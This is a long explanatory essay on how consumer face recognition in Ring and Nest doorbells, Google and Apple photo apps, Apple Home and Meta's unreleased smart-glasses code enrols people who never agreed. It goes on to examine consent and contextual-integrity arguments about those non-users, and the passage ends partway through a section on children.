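# Face recognition in personal photo libraries, home cameras and smart glasses: the risks to people who never agreed

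## How does a photograph become a face profile?

Face recognition software compares images of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. Governments use it to check passports and look for suspects. Households use it mostly to sort photographs and learn who is at the door. Suppose a woman turns on face recognition on her video doorbell from Ring, which Amazon owns. After a friend visits, the app shows her a picture of his face, and she types "Chris" beneath it. On his next visit, her phone shows "Chris at Front Door" instead of "Person at Front Door" (the wording comes from Ring's help page *Familiar Faces*). With one of Google's Nest doorbells, a speaker in the house can say the name aloud. Recognition takes about three seconds, according to Google's *How visitor announcements work*.

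The account owner opened the account, switched the feature on, chose the name and can delete it, while Chris only walked up to a door. Ring lets only her manage the stored faces, so he can't view his own entry, and the company's help page leaves it to her to tell him that it exists. He may not mind, but she made the decision about his face.

The set of stored faces that the doorbell searches is a *face library*, and adding somebody's face to it is *enrolment*, whether or not that person knows. Chris is a *non-user* because the product processes his face although he has no account and no agreement with the company. A courier who happens to be in view is a *bystander*.

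Photo libraries, such as Apple Photos and Google Photos, sort an owner's pictures by the people in them. Home cameras, such as Ring's and Google's Nest models, name people as they arrive. Smart glasses could name whoever the wearer looks at. Meta, which sells camera glasses under the Ray-Ban brand, had written code for this by 2026 but had not switched it on for customers.

### From a picture to a list of numbers

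The software begins with detection, which means finding out whether an image contains a face and where. Apple's research article on its Photos app describes a neural network (a program trained on examples instead of written as rules) that processes the whole picture and returns rectangles around every face and upper body. Detection doesn't identify the person, and a camera can stop at this step. With recognition off, a Nest camera can still send an alert that a person is there.

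Next the software crops and aligns each face. The most careful public account of this step is in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. Clayton Zellmer, who had never used Facebook, sued the company because friends had uploaded photographs of him. According to the ruling, Facebook's software cropped each face, then centred it, turned it to the front and scaled it to a standard size. Sometimes this alignment failed, and the software stopped processing that face.

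A second network turns the aligned crop into a list of numbers called a *face template*. Companies and researchers also call it an embedding, a faceprint, a face model or a face signature. Meta's code for its glasses stores each template as 2,048 numbers, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that examined the app. Apple's network took less than four thousandths of a second per face on the iPhones of the time.

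Those numbers need not be measurements such as the gap between the eyes, although EFF explains faceprints to the public that way. According to the Ninth Circuit's ruling, Facebook's version held no facial features and no distances between them. Apple's account of its training shows why a profile can work without such measurements. Engineers give the network many photographs, sorted by person, and adjust it until images of one person produce lists that lie close together and images of different people produce lists that lie far apart. Apple's training also adds an extra angle between each face and the correct person, so the network must pull one person's images closer together than it would otherwise need to. The network ends up with whatever numbers achieve this, so no single number needs to mean anything on its own.

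The same training lets a product enrol someone its makers have never heard of, such as Chris, from one good image. The network has learned a general way of placing faces rather than a list of people. *DiffMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on face recognition, points out that modern systems can therefore add new people without retraining.

### When two lists count as the same person

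To compare two templates, software commonly treats each as an arrow and measures the angle between them. The usual score is *cosine similarity*. For templates a and b it is

S(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of the arrow, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. The software then checks the score against a *match threshold*. At or above the threshold, it treats the two faces as one person.

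Suppose, for illustration, that a template has only three numbers and the doorbell has stored (2, 1, 2) for Chris. He comes back in different light, and the new template is (2, 2, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Each template is an arrow of length 3, so the score is 8 / (3 × 3), or about 0.89. Then a courier arrives whose template is (1, −2, 2), also of length 3. Compared with Chris's stored template, the sum is 2 − 2 + 4 = 4, and the score is 4/9, or about 0.44.

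| Who is at the door | Score against Chris's template | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris, in new light | 0.89 | "Chris" | "Chris" | stranger |
| The courier | 0.44 | "Chris" | stranger | stranger |

Only the middle setting gets both right. The low one produces a *false match*, in which the system takes one person for another, and the high one fails to recognize Chris. Real faces don't separate this neatly, so some errors remain at any setting. Wang and colleagues use the setting at which the two kinds of error are equally common, which is a convention in research, but a company can choose a different one. An alert naming Chris means that a score was above the setting somebody at the company picked. Ring warns owners that misidentification can occur.

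### Groups first, names afterwards

A photo app starts with thousands of templates and no names. It compares the templates and groups similar ones. Apple does this in two passes, typically overnight while the phone charges. The first pass is strict because it never separates two images once it has joined them, so it leaves many small groups. It also uses the upper body, so the app can match someone who turned away from the camera by their shirt, but only among pictures from the same occasion. The second pass uses faces alone and merges the small groups across days and years. The app then picks out, partly by the size of the groups, the people it will treat as known in that collection.

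All this happens before the owner has typed anything, so someone who appears often enough in her pictures, such as a colleague or a neighbour's child, can already have a group. A stored template or group without a label is an *unnamed profile*.

Naming a face then takes the owner seconds. Google's *Set up & manage your face groups* says that the owner of a Google Photos collection can add a name or nickname to any group. For Nest cameras, Google's *Learn about familiar face detection* says that when an unfamiliar face appears, the app should ask whether the owner knows the person. The owner can enter a description such as "mail carrier" instead of a name. In T3's *Ring’s latest AI feature has completely changed the way I use my video doorbell*, a reviewer praises the feature for sparing him from opening the app whenever the bell rang, and mentions that he could quickly label a new neighbour.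 This is convenient for the owner, who can label the neighbour without asking.

From then on, the software compares every new face with the library. The simplest method picks the closest stored template, if it clears the threshold. Apple keeps several sample templates for each person, works out which mixture of samples best reproduces the new face, and picks the person whose samples contribute most to that mixture. If nobody fits well enough, the software treats the face as unknown.

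### Why a stranger has to be scanned too

Unlocking a phone with a face also involves comparing templates, but the task is much narrower. The phone stores a template that its owner chose to create, and the software checks only whether the face in front of the camera belongs to the same person. Engineers call this one-to-one matching. Someone else's face is involved only if that person picks up the phone and looks at it.

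To name a visitor, the software uses one-to-many matching, which compares the new face with every profile in the library. On a Ring account, that can mean 50 profiles. Each added profile is one more chance of a false match. The software also has to make a template of every stranger's face, because it can identify someone as a stranger only after their template scores below the threshold against every stored one.

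In Zellmer's case, for example, Facebook's software computed a template of his face even though he had no account and could never have been matched. Facebook kept templates only of users, and it compared a face only with the templates of users who were connected to the uploader and had switched recognition on.

Campaigners and companies agree that face recognition cameras process every face they detect. EFF, which opposes Ring's feature, says it will scan everyone who approaches the camera, including canvassers, postal workers and children selling cookies. Ring's own help page says that when the camera detects a face, it adds the person to the library. European regulators apply the same reasoning to a hotel that alerts its manager when a VIP walks in. According to *Take-Aways (AI)*, from the Swiss data law site datenrecht.ch, they say the hotel needs the other guests' consent too, because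 it scans their faces even though it has no template to identify them.

A Ring camera may scan some people passing on the sidewalk, according to EFF, but probably not everyone. Ring gives a recognition range of 9 to 13 feet for its sharper cameras and about 6 feet for the older ones, or less if the camera hangs high. A passer-by across a front garden is therefore probably out of range, but one beside a door that opens onto the street is within it. A company can also scan a face without keeping the template. Facebook deleted Zellmer's within a fraction of a second, whether or not it matched anything, so his was a *transient template*, one that exists only for the comparison. Ring keeps unnamed profiles for a time, as Ring (2025) confirmed in written answers to EFF. One-to-many matching requires a company to compute a stranger's template, but the company can choose whether to store it in case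 the owner wants to name the face later.

### A photograph, a template and a named profile

An app usually shows its owner one small picture with a name under it, which hides three different things. One is the photograph itself. Anyone who knows Chris can recognise him in it, but a stranger learns little more than what he looks like.

The template is the list of numbers that a network computes from that image. Nobody can read it by eye, and one company's network can't directly use a list from another's, because each network arranges faces in its own way. Researchers, including Wang and colleagues, have still rebuilt recognisable faces from the numbers alone, though many engineers long thought these limits made templates safe to store.

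A named profile links face templates to a name and, through the pictures they came from, to times and places. Ring saves each recognised visit to the event history under the visitor's name, even if the owner has turned off alerts for that person. She can filter her recordings to see only Chris, which in effect gives her a log of his visits. Apple's app builds a map of connections in the owner's collection, which the company calls a knowledge graph, on the device itself. It covers important groups of people, frequent places, past trips and the last time she photographed a given person.

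The software can build a face profile without a name. When it recognizes a "new face" from an earlier visit, it links the two visits by the same man. Typing "Chris" later only adds a name to the existing record.

### From photo tagging to live recognition

Social networks brought face recognition to a mass public. Facebook launched Tag Suggestions in 2010. When a user uploaded a photograph, the software looked for that user's friends in it and suggested their names as labels. It worked on pictures that somebody had already chosen to take and post, and it kept templates only of people with accounts. Facebook has since shut the feature down.

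Home cameras dropped both limits, since nobody in their face libraries needs an account with anyone and recognition runs while the visitor is still at the door. In October 2017, Android Police (2017) reported Google's announcement that people would be able to ask its voice assistant who was at the front door and hear a name, based on the face captured by the new Nest doorbell. *Amazon's Ring Adds Facial Recognition, Raising Privacy Questions* (Jungco, 2025) describes the start of Ring's American rollout of facial recognition eight years later, in December 2025.

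With smart glasses, the camera would move with the wearer. In June 2026 the magazine WIRED found code for a feature internally named NameTag in the phone app that accompanies Meta's glasses. According to EFF, the feature would turn every new face in the wearer's line of sight into a template and compare it with those in the wearer's own database. One researcher manually added a face to that database, using a cable and a few commands, and the glasses then detected the face when it came into view. Meta said it was still only exploring the technology, but Horne (2026) notes in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that WIRED found core parts had been in the app since as early as January. The app was on some 50 million phones. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* that Meta removed the code a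 day after WIRED's report.

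## How are people who never signed up enrolled?

Chris's face was already on file when his friend typed his name into the Ring app. An owner can add someone to a face library by naming him, but a camera can also keep profiles of people nobody has named, an owner can let her camera search her photo album, and a company could send profiles to her device. In each case, the person only has to appear in front of a lens. Software can also read a stranger's face without enrolling him, as Facebook did when it made a transient template of Clayton Zellmer's face, but the home cameras and photo apps now on sale mostly keep the face data they compute.

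### Ring stores the face first

Ring launched Familiar Faces in the United States on 9 December 2025. Ring's launch post, *Introducing Familiar Faces* (2025), describes the face library as a list the owner makes herself ("You build your personal directory"), with family members, neighbours and regular delivery drivers as likely entries. The feature is off until she turns it on, requires a paid plan and holds up to 50 profiles.

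According to Ring's help page, when a person comes within range and the camera gets a clear view of their face, the software adds them to a tab called New Faces. The owner then receives an alert such as "New Face at Front Door" and can either type a name, which moves the profile to a second tab called Familiar, or ignore it. An ignored profile stays until the camera has gone 30 days without recognising that person. A letter carrier who comes six days a week may therefore stay there indefinitely, though nobody decided to add him. Ring's line about building a directory is accurate for the names, but the software adds the faces on its own.

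If the owner deletes the letter carrier's profile and he comes back, the camera adds him again as a New Face. Turning off alerts about him doesn't stop the software from recognising him. Ring describes no setting that excludes one person from recognition, so an owner whose friend asks not to be in the library can either delete his profile each time it reappears or turn off recognition for the whole camera.

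Switching it on takes less effort, because one control covers all her current eligible cameras and any she buys later. A camera she puts up by the side gate next year will start with recognition on unless she turns it off there. More cameras are now eligible, too. In 2025 Amazon told EFF in written answers that the feature would work on Ring's 2K and 4K devices. Ring's list now includes several lower-resolution doorbells, some of them models it sold years before the feature existed. A visitor who has walked up to the same doorbell for years cannot see that it has begun to recognise faces.

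Amazon confirmed to EFF that the recognition happens on its servers, not in the doorbell. Ring also stores the profiles there, encrypted. The feature doesn't work with Ring's end-to-end encryption, an optional setting that stops the company from viewing the video. That fits the design, since Amazon's computers can't pick out a face in footage they can't read. An owner who wants names in her alerts has to give up the stronger protection for her visitors as well as herself.

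EFF also asked whether Ring would seek consent from anyone other than the camera's owner. Amazon replied that customers should follow the law and that the app displays a reminder about it.

Ring offers Familiar Faces across the United States and Canada except in Illinois, Texas, Quebec and Portland, Oregon, citing "specific legislation". According to Amazon's *Introducing Familiar Faces*, a British version of the announcement, subscribers in the United Kingdom can also use it, and the app there gives owners information about getting visitors' explicit consent. Amazon's other camera brand, Blink, has a nearly identical feature called Known Faces, which is also off by default and excluded from the same places, according to Blink's *AI Feature*. The exclusions depend on the camera's address, so a woman who lives in Chicago can't be enrolled through her neighbour's Ring doorbell but can be through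 her brother's in Indianapolis.

### Nest leaves the sorting to the household

Google released a similar feature much earlier, in 2017. When a Nest camera sees an unfamiliar face, the app asks the owner whether she knows the person, and if she does, she can save the face to the library. In principle, this differs from Ring because someone in the household decides whether to save the face.

Google's help page describes a list called New faces, where the household can review people the camera has detected and mark each one "Yes", "No" or "Not a person". For the list to work, the system has to keep unfamiliar faces until somebody sorts them. Google doesn't explain what happens to the stored data after a "No", or if nobody answers.

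Ring and Google also differ in who can sort faces. Ring allows only the account owner to do it. Google gives every member of the home access to the library and says they may be able to categorise faces, except for children under 13 in the United States, who still receive the alerts. A flatmate could therefore save and name somebody else's guest. Nest cameras in one home also share one library, so if the household enrols a babysitter at the front door, a new camera in the living room can recognise her from the start. As Google notes, this is convenient for the household.

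Once a person is enrolled, Google adds to the profile automatically, saving snapshots of the face whenever the camera recognises it. In 2026 the company said it would also start refreshing the library automatically with the "most recent and accurate examples", 9to5Google reported. Its writer, who uses a Nest camera daily, welcomed the change because the feature "just doesn't work very well". Better examples should mean fewer wrong names, which is good for visitors too, but they should also keep the profile usable as a visitor ages or grows a beard, without anyone having to enrol him again.

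The same update let the software use clothing and body size to recognise people when their faces aren't visible. If the camera saw a neighbour's face in the morning and she comes back in the same red coat with her back to the lens, the software may still put her name on the clip. Google calls these cues "non-biometric signals" in T3's *Google Home cameras will soon recognise you through your fashion sense*, but only "additional signals" on its help page. Both terms refer to cues used to identify people, and newer Nest cameras store them alongside the face data.

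Where face data is stored depends on the camera model. Newer cameras, which owners set up in the Google Home app, keep it in internal memory, and Google says it uses the cloud for "cleanup" but doesn't store the faces there. Earlier models, set up in the Nest app, send face data to the cloud, where Google encrypts it and says it does not access it. Walmart's onn cameras, which also work with Google's system, store theirs in the cloud. A visitor would have to know the camera's model to know where his template is stored. Google disabled the feature in Illinois "as a precaution", according to a footnote in *Familiar face detection*, an older version of its help page.

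### Photo apps enrol everyone in the picture

A photo app can enrol anyone the owner has photographed or been sent a picture of, including people who live on another continent, while a doorbell can enrol only people who come to the door.

Google Photos enrolls people through a single setting called Face Groups. While it is on, the software makes face models, Google's name for templates, and groups them. Google treats the setting as the account holder's request for these models, although most of the faces in her photos belong to other people. Google says some jurisdictions may treat the models as biometric data, and it doesn't offer the feature everywhere.

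Only the account holder can see the groups and labels, and they don't travel with a photo when she shares it. This sensibly keeps her labels private, but it also hides the records from the people in them. If ten friends photograph Chris at a party and all ten use Face Groups, ten accounts can each hold their own models of his face. He can't see any of them, even if he uses Google Photos himself. His friends may also improve the records unintentionally, because the app sometimes asks them whether two groups show the same person. As with Nest, clothing helps the app group photos when the face is hidden, provided that the photos were taken close together in time. The models last as long as the setting stays on and the account stays active, with some exceptions that Google's *Face Groups retention policy* sets out.

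Apple Photos does the equivalent work on the owner's device. According to Apple, the overnight grouping would include every person the software observes, but a filter removes faces that are too unclear to represent well. Someone who walked through the background of one beach photo probably ends up in a tiny group that never appears in the owner's People album. Covering part of the face offers only partial protection, because during the pandemic Apple drew artificial masks onto its training photos so that the network would learn to rely on the rest of the face.

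Apple's main privacy argument is that all of this runs locally, so the company doesn't need to receive anyone's face template. This substantially protects people from Apple and from anyone who breaks into its servers. It doesn't affect whether the person in the photo knows about the profile, and the phone's owner is often the one party he would be concerned about having it.

### From the photo album to the front door

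Apple Home, Apple's app for household devices, can use names from a personal photo library to identify people on a home camera. According to the iOS 16 edition of Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, a card offers to turn on Face Recognition when the owner adds a compatible camera or doorbell. She then chooses who can use her photo library for it. "Never" limits recognition to faces she has added from camera clips, "Only Me" puts names from her photos into her own alerts, and "Everyone in this Home" puts them into the whole household's alerts.

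Suppose a camera's owner tagged a cousin in wedding pictures three years ago. The first time he comes to her house, the doorbell can announce him by name. Ring and Nest would need to have seen him at least once before. The cousin agreed, at most, to be in a wedding photo, and the owner may have tagged him only to find the picture again. With the household option, her husband's phone shows the name too.

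For people who aren't in the owner's photos, Apple Home works more like Ring. The app lists unidentified visitors under "Recent", and the owner can tap one and add a name or a description such as "Mail Carrier". People wearing masks don't appear in that list.

Apple protects the data more strongly than Ring does. According to Apple's *HomeKit camera security*, the camera sends its video to a hub in the house, such as an Apple TV, which analyses the frames. The names and face images go to iCloud with end-to-end encryption, so Apple can't read them. The face images come from the owner's photos, if she opts in, or from earlier camera footage. The system then adds the identification to the data attached to each clip. In the 2026 software, written summaries of clips can also include names from the photo library, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Home App*.

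On 15 October 2026 Apple announced the Apple Home Collection, its own recommended range of household devices, developed with LG Electronics and the energy company Schneider Electric. LG makes the range's four cameras, which are a doorbell, a floodlight, an outdoor model and an indoor one. According to the press release, all four recognise people, familiar faces and pets. Apple emphasises encryption in the announcement and says that neither it nor either manufacturer can read the data. On some paid plans, owners can also search their footage by describing what they want in ordinary language. The first products go on sale in December 2026. Apple previously supported home face recognition on other makers' cameras and is now promoting it in cameras designed to its own specification.

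Two days earlier the company had announced a product with a much stricter rule. HomeView is a screen for the home that recognises up to six people and shows each their own calendar and apps. Apple representatives told the blogger John Gruber that, to be recognised, each person needs their own registered device, which must be on the home's Wi-Fi network and recently unlocked (Miller, 2026, *Here’s how HomeView’s facial recognition works*). The owner can't enrol even a frequent visitor who has no such device. Guests can still use shared music and photo albums, according to MacRumors' *HomeView Touts These 5 Privacy Features* (2026).

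The comparison isn't quite fair to doorbells. HomeView serves the people it recognises, whereas a doorbell alert is meant to tell the owner about somebody else, so a doorbell that could recognise only the residents would be of little use when a visitor came. Still, Apple evidently can tie a person's face profile to a device they control when the purpose allows it. HomeView can also act as the hub for the new LG cameras, so one device could apply the strict rule to people in the kitchen and the looser one to people at the door.

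### Profiles that the company sends

In all of these products the faces come from the owner's cameras and pictures. The code that WIRED found in Meta's app in June 2026 raised the possibility of another source. WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* describes three AI models that Meta had already sent from its servers to customers' phones. One detects faces in the glasses' view, one crops them, and one turns each crop into a template. Two outside researchers, one at EFF and one known by the pseudonym Buchodi, reproduced key parts of the analysis.

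If Meta had switched NameTag on, the app would have cropped and indexed every face that didn't match anyone in the database on the wearer's phone, and saved it to a folder marked "pending". This is similar to Ring's New Faces tab, except that the folder could have included people who had never approached anyone's house, such as someone sitting across from the wearer on a train.

The database was set up to receive updates from Meta. WIRED couldn't establish whose faces it would contain, who would create the profiles or how many people it could cover. The updates might be harmless, for example if they only copied a wearer's saved contacts from an old phone to a new one. A version of the app from May called the feature "Connections" and invited wearers to "remember the people you met", which suggests a similarly limited purpose. But the same channel could also deliver profiles of people the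 wearer had never met. Meta could easily do this because its social networks are full of named photographs, though nothing in the reported code shows that it planned to.

Meta disputed the story. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, answered questions about how the feature worked by writing that "the feature does not exist", and its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called the reporting "incredibly misleading". Constantin reports that Stone also described the work as "purely exploratory", with no final decision made. These objections are partly fair, because no customer could use NameTag and software companies often ship code that they never activate. But code that can find, crop and encode faces does exist. According to a follow-up by WIRED, Meta also declined to answer ten questions, including whether it had already built the database, how long the app would keep strangers'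 faces and whether those faces would ever go back to Meta's servers. It wouldn't confirm whether it was building the tool for blind people, the use that critics would find hardest to oppose.

On 5 June, the day after the story, Meta released a version of the app without the recognition software, the "Person recognized" alert or the pending folder. A label in an internal menu and a dead link to a recognised person's profile remained. Meta didn't explain the removal or say whether it still intended to pursue the feature. On 22 September, *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026), a post on the blog SmarterArticles, still described the code as gone.

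### The products side by side

The entries below come from the makers' pages, except those for NameTag, which come from WIRED's analysis of the code. "None" in the last column means the maker describes no notice to the person whose face is enrolled.

| Product | Who or what triggers enrolment | Where the templates sit | What happens to strangers | Notice to the non-user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring Familiar Faces | The camera, once the owner has turned the feature on | Amazon's cloud | The library keeps them as New Faces for 30 days after the last sighting | None from Ring, which asks owners to tell the people they name |
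| Google Nest | A household member who saves a face | The camera's memory on newer models, the cloud on older ones | They wait in a New faces list for the household to sort | None from Google, which tells households to get permission where the law requires it |
| Google Photos | The app, while Face Groups is on | Google's storage, under the owner's account | The app groups similar faces without a name | None |
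| Apple Photos | The app, overnight | The owner's device | The app groups them and filters out unclear faces | None |
| Apple Home | The owner, who tags someone in Photos or names a recent visitor | iCloud, end-to-end encrypted | The app lists them under Recent | None |
| Meta NameTag (never released) | Unknown | The wearer's phone | The app would have saved them to a "pending" folder | None known |

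Ring comes closest to telling people, but its request to owners doesn't cover anyone in the New Faces tab. Owners often don't know who these people are, and Ring has their face templates but not their names, so notifying them would be difficult anyway.

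## Can one person consent for another?

The woman with the Ring doorbell agreed to face recognition when she turned on Familiar Faces, but Chris didn't. If her agreement can also count for him, most enrolment in these products is easy to defend, because an owner has usually turned the feature on. If it can't, the companies need another justification for keeping his face on file.

Most accounts of valid consent include much the same conditions in different words. The person must know what will happen and agree to a specific purpose, so agreeing to one use doesn't mean agreeing to every later one. They must be free to refuse without serious consequences and to change their mind afterwards. Consent must come from the person it affects or from someone with the standing to decide for them, such as a parent deciding for a small child.

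Here is how four people who could easily end up in a household's face library fare on those conditions.

| Condition | Friend who posed for a photo | Courier | Live-in carer | Child of the house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows what will happen | Knows about the picture, not the template | May see a camera, can't see whether it recognises faces | May know about the camera, but not what its software does | Too young to understand |
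| Agrees to a specific purpose | Yes, to a picture of the evening | No, she came to leave a parcel | Perhaps to security, if her employer explained it | A parent chooses the purpose |
| Is free to refuse | Yes, he could have stepped out of the shot | Only by not delivering | Only by risking her job, and her home with it | No |
| Can withdraw | If he learns of the profile and the owner agrees | Would have to ask at every house | Can ask, but the profile may outlast the job | Perhaps years later |
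| Gives the consent personally | For the picture only | No | If anybody asks her | No, a parent answers |

The lack of consent is easiest to fix in the friend's case. The owner knows him and could message him to ask, and he could refuse without losing much.

The courier meets none of the conditions. SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that its drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day. If one door in thirty had recognition switched on, she would approach five such cameras a day without knowing which ones they were. US Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, warned in a press release that drivers might have to make separate deletion requests "at hundreds or thousands of homes", according to The Record's *Lawmaker calls facial recognition doorbell cameras privacy nightmare*. A sign beside the doorbell would tell her about the camera, but she would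 be no freer to skip the house.

The carer is a harder case because, even if her employer tells her everything, she may not be free to refuse.

### Why the owner's opt-in doesn't reach the visitor

Written out as steps, the argument against counting the owner's agreement as the visitor's looks like this:

1. To name visitors, the software has to compute a template of each visitor's face, and it may store it.
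2. If consent is what makes this acceptable, it must come from the visitor or from someone entitled to decide for him.
3. The owner is entitled to decide about her door, her camera and her account, but not about another adult's face.
4. The visitor hasn't agreed in some other way, because walking up to a door isn't agreement to something he doesn't know about.
5. So the owner's opt-in doesn't make the scan acceptable on grounds of consent.

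Markey (2025) wrote to Amazon's chief executive that the opt-in "does not extend to individuals who are unknowingly captured on video".

The first step describes how the software works, and the companies don't dispute it. The third is hard to deny, though a defender might say that guests accept the rules of the house when they visit. That works for rules they know about, such as taking off their shoes. By the same reasoning, the fourth step could weaken over time. If everybody knew that doorbells recognise faces, coming to the door might count as acceptance, at least for people who, unlike the courier, are free to stay away.

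The second step applies only if the company relies on the visitor's consent. The company can instead offer another reason for recognising him, such as the household's interest in knowing who is outside. The argument therefore shows that the owner turning on face recognition doesn't count as the visitor's consent, but not that recognising him is wrong. Campaigners sometimes make the conclusion sound broader than this.

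### What Amazon told Senator Markey

Markey asked Amazon how Ring would obtain informed consent from everyone whose biometric data its devices capture, including passers-by, delivery workers and guests. Ring (2025) replied on 21 November, about two weeks before the launch. It gave much the same answer it had given EFF, pointing to the in-app reminder about laws that "may require obtaining consent", and added that the app tells owners the feature uses biometric data. Markey next asked how Amazon notifies people approaching a house that it may collect their biometric data, and Ring referred him to its previous answer.

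So Amazon offers the people in front of the camera no notice and no chance to agree or refuse. Someone who wants a recording of themselves deleted should contact the device owner, who according to the letter is "best positioned" to find the video. This is reasonable for video, since Amazon doesn't know who Chris is and his friend does. But it doesn't help with a template in the New Faces tab, which the owner may never have looked at.

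Ring also defends the feature in the letter, since it reduces alerts about the routine comings and goings of familiar people. It adds that face recognition is a common feature of security cameras "and therefore one that customers expect". Markey, however, had asked about people who aren't customers. Markey (2026) wrote again the following February, after a Super Bowl advertisement for another Ring feature drew a backlash, and complained that Amazon had "no comparable consent mechanism" for people who don't own the device.

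People who aren't notified will also often find it difficult to show that the software processed their faces. In September 2026 Amazon sought to have a lawsuit over Familiar Faces dismissed, arguing in part that the plaintiffs hadn't shown this (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*).

Other camera makers also leave consent to the owner. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) examined the privacy policies of 20 makers of video doorbells and home cameras. Eleven policies clearly acknowledged that the products collect data about non-users. Four didn't mention non-users, including the policy of Blink, Amazon's other camera brand. No policy fully provided a practical way for non-users to learn about the recording and object to it. Eight partly did, and twelve offered nothing.

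The policies do contain disclaimers. Nest's begins "You (not Nest) are responsible". Arlo, whose cameras have a person recognition feature, says owners may need to notify people and get their consent, depending on where the camera is. EZVIZ goes furthest, because its customers "warrant" that they have obtained the approval of anyone whose information they submit. Taken literally, this means a customer whose camera records her postman has promised the company that he agreed, even if she has never thought about consent.

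### Privacy that depends on other people's choices

Liu and colleagues call the underlying problem *interdependent privacy*, meaning that one person's decisions affect the privacy of others. They trace the term to *Interdependent Privacy* (Biczók and Chia, 2013), a paper about social networks, where someone who installs an app can give its maker information about their friends. An economist would call this an externality, like pollution, because the person who decides gets the benefit while others bear some of the harm.

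If Chris switches off Face Groups in his own Google Photos account, the setting doesn't change for the ten friends who have party pictures of him. Even if nine of them switch it off too, the tenth friend's account can still hold a template of his face, so his privacy depends on everyone who has a picture of him.

This is why asking each user to manage their own settings can't solve the problem. But it doesn't settle whether the tenth friend has done anything wrong, because nearly everything people do affects others somehow.

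Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy tries to answer this question. Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that people should gather and share information in ways that suit the setting it belongs to. For example, a patient tells her doctor things she wouldn't want her employer to know, and the doctor would breach her privacy by telling the employer, even if no one else found out. In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2010) therefore denied that the right to privacy is a right to control one's information or to keep others from having it.

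Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any movement of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and the terms on which it moves. Consent is one of many possible terms, along with "in confidence", "required by law" and "reciprocal". A new practice that changes any of the five in a way the setting's norms don't allow is, on the face of it, a violation. She then asks whose interests the practice serves, which moral and political values are at stake, and whether it helps the setting fulfill its purpose. Existing norms are favored by default, but a better practice can replace them.

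Nissenbaum's example of a camera in a public place applies directly to doorbell cameras. Defenders of the camera say that anyone passing could have seen the same people. Nissenbaum replies that the camera changes the terms on which people are seen, because they can no longer see who is watching them.

On Nissenbaum's account, the verdict on the party photograph depends on what the friend does with it. When Chris posed, he could see the phone, he knew who was holding it, and the picture showed one evening. Participants in *User Perception of Privacy with Ubiquitous Devices* (2021) thought that asking before taking someone's picture was a moral responsibility and basic manners. If the friend then lets her home camera use names from her album, as Apple Home allows, the information is still about Chris, but it now consists of a face template and the fact that he is at the house at 6.40 on a Tuesday.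 A camera sends it, her husband's phone may receive it, and Chris can't see any of this. That is a violation on the face of it, although Nissenbaum's further questions might excuse it, since hosts have always wanted to know which friend is at the door.

If the friend only searches her album for pictures of Chris, contextual integrity gives much less reason to object. She already had the photographs and nothing has gone to anyone else, so only the use has changed. Nissenbaum writes that the computer scientist Anupam Datta has pressed her to add use to the list, and that she is "increasingly persuaded". Without that addition, the theory permits much of what worries people about face libraries.

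The theory is also vulnerable to changing habits because it relies on existing norms. If doorbells identify every visitor by name for the next twenty years, being named at the door will be the norm. Nissenbaum concedes a related objection, that established practices may simply be the ones powerful people like, and hopes her further questions would reveal this.

Nissenbaum (2011) is sceptical of consent as a general solution. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, she calls it a fundamental flaw to assume that an individual dealing with a data collector can understand everything relevant to the choice. She was writing about websites, where the individual at least receives a privacy policy.

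### Memory, private albums and passers-by

People recognise their friends without asking permission. If the woman had looked out of the window, she would have known Chris at once, and it would be absurd to say that she needed his consent to remember his face. This seems to justify the alert itself when it concerns someone she already knows, because it gives her information she would have got by looking.

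But she wouldn't have written down the time of every visit, and she couldn't have recognised him from another country while her phone was in her pocket. Her memory also fades, and it isn't stored on Amazon's servers. Chris remembers her too, but he has no similar record of her movements. The comparison gets weaker the less she knows the person. Few householders could recognise a courier who came once, three weeks ago, but Ring's software is designed to. So the comparison with human memory is a good defence of naming friends, but a poor one of the visit log and the New Faces tab.

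Another reply is that a private album harms nobody. This is mostly true of an album that stays on its owner's phone. People wrote names on the backs of photographs long before computers could sort them, and templates that never leave the device mainly make the search faster. But the album has to stay private, and the Apple Home setting shows how easily the names in it can be put to another use. An act can also need permission even if it harms nobody. Someone who lets himself into a neighbour's house, looks around and leaves everything in place has done no harm, but the neighbour still has a complaint. The comparison is too harsh on the album's owner, since the album belongs to her, but the same principle applies.

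The strongest objection to requiring consent is that nobody can get it from every passer-by, so the requirement amounts to a ban. This objection is decisive against requiring consent for the scan itself. The software has to scan a face before it can tell whether the person is a stranger, so nobody can ask first. Courts have had to deal with this problem too, including in Zellmer's case. Researchers have proposed gestures and markers that would signal refusal to a camera, but these only work if people use them in advance and manufacturers agree to respect them.

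The objection that requiring consent amounts to a ban is much weaker when the consent is for storage. A doorbell could discard every face template that doesn't match, as Facebook did with Zellmer's, and keep only those of people the owner knows and has asked. The owner would lose the New Faces list and have to enrol friends some other way, perhaps from a photo they send her. That is a real drawback, but well short of a ban. Markey would accept a ban, since he has asked Amazon to discontinue the feature altogether.

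### People who can't consent, or can't easily refuse

Parents make many decisions for small children, and Nissenbaum lists a parent's or guardian's consent as an ordinary way for information to move. A parent who enrols her own eight-year-old in her home camera's face recognition, to get an alert when he is home from school, is using that authority normally. Her authority doesn't extend to the neighbour's boy who comes home with him, whose own parents could be asked.

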